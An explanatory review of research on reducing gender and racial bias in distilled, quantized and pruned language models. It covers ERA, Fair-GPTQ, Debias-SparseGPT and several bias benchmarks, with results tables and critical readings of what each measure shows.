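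A simple test would count the completions from the plain and corrected students that contain both male and female words, then recalculate the ratio for each student without those completions. Some of them would be about two people, so readers would also need to check whether the pronouns for any one person change gender. A more direct test would give both students openings such as "She lost" and compare the probabilities of "her" and "his".

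### Correcting bias during compression or afterwards

Fine-tuning on swapped text seems to achieve nearly as much as ERA, and it is the option left to someone who downloads a finished student. ERA saves a second round of training for anyone who is distilling a model anyway, and this convenience is a stronger reason to choose it than the small difference in balance.

Two more recent methods build the correction into forms of compression that need no retraining at all. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. A standard method, GPTQ, rounds the weights one layer at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate, so that the layer's output on some sample text changes as little as possible. Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2025), in *Fair-GPTQ*, added a penalty for treating two groups differently. Their method chooses the new weights W′ to minimise

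$$\|WX_0 - W'X_0\|^2 + \|WX_1 - W'X_1\|^2 + \alpha\,\|W'(X_0 - X_1)\|^2$$

W is a layer's original weights. X₀ and X₁ are the layer's inputs for a stereotyped sentence and for a copy that names a different group, such as "He is good at math" and "She is good at math". The first two terms keep the layer's outputs close to the original ones. The third pulls the outputs for the two sentences closer together, and α sets its strength. The researchers used 4,212 sentence pairs from StereoSet and applied the penalty to two weight matrices in each layer.

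Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. SparseGPT removes those that affect a layer's output least and adjusts the rest. In *Debias-SparseGPT* (Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues, 2026), the added term is

$$\|W(X_0 - X_1) - \tilde{W}(X_0 - X_1)\|^2$$

where W̃ stands for the pruned weights. The two penalties look alike but have different aims. Suppose the original layer's outputs for "he" and "she" differ by 10 units. Fair-GPTQ tries to make the difference smaller than 10. Debias-SparseGPT tries to keep it at 10, and penalises 8 as much as 12. It is designed to stop pruning from adding bias, not to remove what was already there, whereas ERA and Fair-GPTQ try to improve on the original model.

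Both papers use UnQover, a set of questions such as which of two people is likely to fail a driving test. The right answer is that the question can't be answered from the text. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Method and model | Original | Ordinary compression | With the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-GPTQ, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.6 | 33.3 | 58.9 |
| Fair-GPTQ, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.1 | 14.0 | 26.7 |
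| Fair-GPTQ, Mistral-7B (base) | 24.9 | 27.6 | 26.7 |
| Debias-SparseGPT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one weight in four removed | 30.1 | 35.6 | 60.5 |
| Debias-SparseGPT, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, one in four removed | 73.2 | 70.6 | 74.4 |
| Debias-SparseGPT, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, two in four removed | 73.2 | 28.5 | 24.9 |

The largest gains are an unreliable guide to other models. Fair-GPTQ's results depend heavily on α. Mistral-7B-Instruct's score rose to 75.5 when α was 0.25, then fell to 39.5 when it was 0.5. More encouragingly, when Proskurina and colleagues ran a control experiment on a small model using pairs of unrelated sentences, the bias score hardly changed, so rounding the weights differently is not enough to produce the effect.

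Fair-GPTQ's closest counterpart to the BOLD results is a test of 388 occupations that measures how often a model prefers the stereotyped gender, with 50 as the neutral score. Compared with ordinary quantization, Fair-GPTQ lowered the score from 80.3 to 66.4 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 63.8 to 49.6 for Llama, but raised it from 88.6 to 90.9 for Qwen-3-8B. Perplexity rose by 7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and by 22% for an older model, OPT-6.7B. Fair-GPTQ's penalty also shrinks every difference between paired sentences, including those a model needs for correct pronouns, a weakness it shares with ERA.

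Debias-SparseGPT's best result is hard to explain from its design. A method that preserves the original differences should keep Llama's score near its original 30.1, but the score doubled. When Proskurina and colleagues removed the same share of Llama's weights without having to take one from every group of four, the score was only 34.9. They suggest that Llama's answers changed so much because the original model had low confidence in them. On most of the nine models, the gain over SparseGPT was under five points, with almost no change in perplexity.

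The method did worst when two of every four weights were removed, which is the setting where pruning is most useful. Qwen then generated text 2.7 times as fast on suitable hardware, but the added term lowered its UnQover score. Adding 256 ordinary dialogues to the sample text raised the score to 47.3, above SparseGPT's 42.5 with the same dialogues but still far below the original 73.2.

Neither paper shows whether it is better to correct bias during compression or afterwards. The *Fair-GPTQ* paper reports that its method did about as well on tests of racial stereotypes as iterative null-space projection, an existing way of reducing bias, but that result does not cover gender. The pruning experiments compare only pruning methods. Gupta and colleagues' fine-tuning test is more direct evidence, and in it the two approaches performed about equally well.

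Whichever order a developer chooses, the model needs testing in its final form. A distilled student for a phone may well be quantized too, and Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues found in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* that quantization had mixed effects across 13 benchmarks. It could make models less toxic, for example, but had no significant effect on sentiment. A ratio of 0.901 measured before quantization may therefore not hold afterward.

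## Checking other measures of bias and other groups

A model that writes about men and women equally often may still associate them with different subjects, or treat them differently when a developer uses it for another task. Gupta and colleagues tested their method on both problems and found no consistent improvement in either. They also tried it on race, where it reduced bias much less than it did for gender.

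### Associations in the model's internal vectors

The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) compares the vectors that a model computes for different groups of words. The researchers used three of its tests:

- Test 6 compares male names (John, Paul) and female names (Amy, Lisa) with words for career (salary, office) and family (wedding, children).
- Test 7 compares words for maths (algebra, geometry) and the arts (poetry, dance) with male words (he, brother) and female words (she, sister).
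- Test 8 is like test 7 but has science words (physics, NASA) in place of maths.

In test 6, each name gets a score, which is its average similarity to the career words minus its average similarity to the family words. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. The effect size (ES) then compares the male names X with the female names Y:

$$ES = \frac{s_X - s_Y}{\sigma}$$

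Here s_X and s_Y are the average scores of the male and female names, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores of all the names together.

Suppose, for example, that the male names average 0.05, the female names average 0.01 and the standard deviation of all the scores is 0.08. The difference between the averages is 0.04, and dividing it by 0.08 gives an effect size of 0.5. Zero means no measured difference. A positive value means the vectors match the stereotype, with men closer to careers, maths or science, and a negative value means the reverse. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, as Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) note in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*.

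In GPT-2, a word's vector depends on the sentence around it, so CEAT picks a random occurrence of each word from Reddit comments, calculates the effect size, and repeats this 10,000 times. The final figure is an average that gives less weight to more variable samples.

| Model | Test 6: career and family | Test 7: maths and arts | Test 8: science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (teacher) | 0.326 | −0.139 | −0.040 |
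| Public DistilGPT-2 | 0.584 | 0.114 | −0.078 |
| Plain student | 0.314 | 0.311 | −0.065 |
| Teacher-probability modification alone (max) | 0.245 | 0.223 | −0.113 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation alone | 0.366 | 0.274 | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.532 | 0.352 | 0.260 |

The student with the most balanced text has larger effect sizes than the plain student on all three tests. On test 8, the plain student's vectors place science very slightly closer to women, while the corrected student's place it closer to men.

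The figures are good evidence that more balanced text did not bring weaker associations, but it is less certain that ERA strengthened them. The public DistilGPT-2 and the plain student had no bias correction, yet they differ by 0.270 on test 6 and 0.197 on test 7. Those differences are larger than the increases of 0.218 and 0.041 under the full method. Only the change on test 8, 0.325, is far outside the difference between the two uncorrected students, and the results for uncompressed GPT-2 on that test are erratic, with 0.752 under augmentation alone and 0.268 under the full method. The study reports no repeated training runs that would show how much of this is chance.

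Test 6 also measures something that ERA did not directly target, because the word list contains no first names. "John" stays in the same passages about offices and salaries even when the pronouns change. The increases on tests 7 and 8 are more surprising, since augmentation should make "he" and "she" appear equally often near "algebra" or "poetry". They may occur because the training objective corrects only the output probabilities, and two internal vectors can stay far apart even if the model makes similar predictions from them.

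### Predicting professions from biographies

The second check used a dataset that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Bias in Bios*. It contains 396,347 biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. A classifier predicts the profession from the text.

The true positive rate for a profession is the share of its members whom the classifier identifies correctly. If it recognises 80% of male surgeons and 70% of female surgeons, the difference is 0.10. Gupta and colleagues averaged this difference over all the professions. A lower average is better, although individual professions can still have large differences when the average is low.

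The difference was 0.1003 for the plain student and 0.1020 for the student with the full correction. Their accuracy was also almost the same, at 0.815 and 0.817. The researchers got a better result with a much simpler remedy, deleting words such as "he", "she" and "Mrs" from the biographies before training the classifier. This reduced the difference by about a third, to 0.0658, with an accuracy of 0.815.

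The set-up helps explain why ERA made no difference here. The researchers froze the language model, so training on the biographies could not change its weights. The model converted each biography into vectors, and a small classifier learned which tokens to weight most heavily and which profession to predict. ERA had evidently left enough information in the vectors to distinguish "he" from "she", which the model must do to write correct pronouns.

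The classifier could then learn stereotypes from its own training data. If most of the nurses in the biographies are women, treating "she" as evidence for nursing raises accuracy, regardless of what the language model would write after "She works as a". ERA balanced the language model's training text but left the biographies unchanged. Deleting the gendered words removes the most obvious clue. The remaining difference may come from subtler clues in how people describe men and women, or from professions with few examples of one gender.

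*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) offers some support for this explanation. It measured how easily a program could extract a person's gender from the vectors of BERT-type models, using the same biographies. For the last layer of BERT-large, the score was 23.08 originally, 20.34 when counterfactual data augmentation came after the main training, and 11.98 when the model trained on augmented text from the start. An ERA student begins with layers copied from its teacher, so its training is closer to augmentation after the main training.

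Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also trained whole models to predict professions. Gender then became much harder to extract from the vectors, so they suggested that much of the remaining bias comes from the classifier on top. In the ERA experiment, only the classifier learned from the biographies, so it could account for at least as much of the bias there. Training it on both original and gender-swapped biographies would test this directly. If the biographies are the main cause, the difference should shrink for both the plain and corrected students.

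### Why measures of bias disagree

Gupta and colleagues compare their findings with those of *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020). That study used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), the forerunner of CEAT, on embeddings that give each word a single fixed vector. The researchers increased or reduced the bias in these vectors, built systems on them, and measured how the systems' errors differed between groups, repeating this for hundreds of models.

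WEAT did not consistently predict bias in use. The two measures had a moderate positive correlation in coreference resolution, which means deciding whom a pronoun refers to, but only for one of the two kinds of word vector. In English hate speech detection, the direction of the correlation depended on how the researchers had altered the vectors. For gender in Spanish hate speech, they found no positive correlation. All these tasks involved classification. The ERA study extends the comparison to generated text, though with nine models instead of hundreds.

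Later work suggests that part of the mismatch comes from measuring different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the application tests themselves. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even where WEAT measured no bias, the coreference systems scored about 0.1 worse on one set of sentences than the other. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five language models on *Bias in Bios* and found that some vector-based measures tracked the gender gap closely, while CrowS-Pairs tracked it less closely.

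The results also depend on which text the vectors come from. Orgad and colleagues had found a strong correlation between how easily gender could be extracted from a model's vectors and how biased the model was in use. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the test with vectors from WinoBias sentences instead of the task's own data, and the correlation disappeared. One measure accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the other (r² = 0.025).

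The ERA tests use different tasks and outputs. BOLD measures which gender a model mentions after a profession, CEAT compares names and school subjects in Reddit comments, and the biography task asks for a profession when the text already makes the gender clear. Gupta and colleagues call the result surprising, but there was little reason to expect a single correction to improve all three. They conclude that fairness depends on the task and the outputs, so it makes no sense to call a model fair in general. This view is now common. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) says in its review of earlier work that researchers increasingly treat bias as "a family of context-dependent measurements".

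### Bias scores and debiasing in small models

A small model can also score well on a bias test because it lacks ability. *Beyond Bias Scores* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2025) tested nine models with 0.5 to 5 billion parameters on BBQ, the multiple-choice questions that Rath also used. On a scale from −100% to 100%, nearly all the bias scores fell within 15 points of zero.

For questions that give enough information to choose a person, the score is twice the share of stereotyped answers among those other than "unknown", minus 1. Random guessing therefore gives the neutral score, as it does on CrowS-Pairs, and here that score is zero. Manduru and Domeniconi call this failure vacuous neutrality. The Qwen models had bias scores near zero but answered only about 16% of the ambiguous questions correctly. After further checks on how models handled ambiguity and whether they favoured a particular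 answer position, only the two Phi models had passed every stage.

Rath produced a similar failure on purpose. When correct refusals made up 1% to 7% of a small model's training examples, the model chose "unknown" on nearly every ambiguous question and improved on every fairness score that doesn't account for how often a model refuses. But the model had also learned to choose an "unknown" type of answer whenever one was available. It chose "Cannot be determined" on 63% to 95% of science questions that did have an answer, compared with 14% before training.

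Rath also found that multiple-choice results predicted free-text results poorly. When the distilled models answered without options, only 2% to 3% of their stereotyped answers were to questions on which distillation had turned a refusal into a stereotyped answer in the multiple-choice test. The ERA study found a mismatch in the opposite direction, with free text improving but not performance on a classification task.

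Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, studied whether a correction survives when a developer debiases the teacher first and then distils it. They looked at a different kind of bias, a model's reliance on shortcuts in its training data. For example, a model may predict that one sentence follows from another whenever the two share many words. The researchers trained text and image models of several sizes with eight debiasing methods, distilled them into smaller models, and ran each experiment three times.

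The students scored 5.1 points lower than their teachers on ordinary test examples and 7.3 points lower on the harder ones, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A larger teacher did not reliably help, and debiasing worked best when teacher and student were similar in size. On the harder examples, students trained with a debiasing method but no teacher did about as well as the distilled students.

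Better training data was the most effective of three remedies, reducing the loss on the harder examples from 7.3 points to 5.4. Distilling in several small steps reduced it to 5.9, and starting the student from the teacher's weights reduced it to 6.5. The paper reports that the gap between ordinary and harder examples grew by 12.7 points, but this is hard to reconcile with average losses of 5.1 and 7.3, which would widen the gap by only 2.2.

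These results give a reason to correct bias during distillation instead of relying on a corrected teacher, although they do not concern gender in generated text. As in the ERA experiments, changes to the training data helped most. For future work, Cheng and colleagues propose adding counterfactual data augmentation to distillation, which ERA had already done for gender in 2022.

### Portrayals of four racial groups

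Gupta and colleagues also adapted ERA to four groups in the United States: African, Asian, European, and Hispanic and Latino Americans. Because a word has no single opposite among four groups, the program replaced each name or racial term with a random one of the same type from another group. It made replacements in about 65% of the training sequences.

This swap is cruder than the one for gender. It changes first names and surnames independently, so one person can end up with a mismatched pair. Many entries in the lists have other meanings. "Washington" is on the list of African American surnames and "May" is on the list of Asian first names, so the program could presumably replace the name of a city or a month. It also swaps "black" and "white", which often describe objects.

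The models then completed BOLD's prompts about race, and a classifier judged whether each text portrayed the person positively, negatively or neutrally. The measure is the ratio of positive to negative texts, which should be the same for every group if the model is fair.

| | Plain student | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 1.219 | 1.056 |
| Asian American | 1.653 | 1.404 |
| European American | 1.364 | 1.145 |
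| Hispanic and Latino | 1.049 | 0.870 |
| Mean of the four ratios | 1.321 | 1.119 |
| Reported spread | 0.258 | 0.222 |
| Spread divided by mean | 0.195 | 0.198 |

Two labels in the paper need correcting. The values in the column headed "variance" match the standard deviation of the four ratios; the variance for the plain student would be about 0.065. The last row, used here for the full method, is labelled as having no augmentation, the same label as an earlier row with different results. The last row's label is almost certainly a misprint, because the accompanying text discusses using the two changes together.

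The reported spread fell by 14%, which the researchers describe as promising but not substantial. However, the ratio of positive to negative texts fell for every group, and smaller numbers tend to have a smaller spread. The spread hardly changed relative to the mean. Hispanic and Latino Americans had the lowest ratio at the start and the largest percentage fall, and the model went from producing slightly more positive than negative texts about them to slightly more negative than positive.

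The shares of positive and negative texts support the same reading. For the plain student, positive texts outnumbered negative ones by 15 percentage points for Asian Americans and by 2 points for Hispanic and Latino Americans. After correction, the figures were 9 and −4, so the gap between the groups stayed at 13 points. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that ERA made the portrayals more equal, and ERA did make them less favourable overall.

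Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random swaps and mismatched names limited the gain. They add that names are a weak sign of race, and that the program also changed passages about people outside the United States, to whom the American categories may not apply.

### Languages, genders and metrics

The study covers only English. The researchers point out that the approach may be hard to transfer to other languages. In Spanish, for instance, adjectives and articles also change with gender, so replacing a noun alone would often produce an ungrammatical sentence.

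The study also treats gender as either male or female. Gupta and colleagues did this because language models often represent non-binary people too poorly for a meaningful analysis, but they acknowledge that it doesn't fully reflect reality. The singular "they" has no obvious partner in a list of opposite pairs, and the equitability ratio counts only male-leaning and female-leaning texts.

Gupta and colleagues ask readers to interpret the results in light of the measures they used, because other researchers had found serious flaws in comparable tests, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. They also warn that someone could use the same techniques to do harm, for example by removing every mention of a group from the training text.
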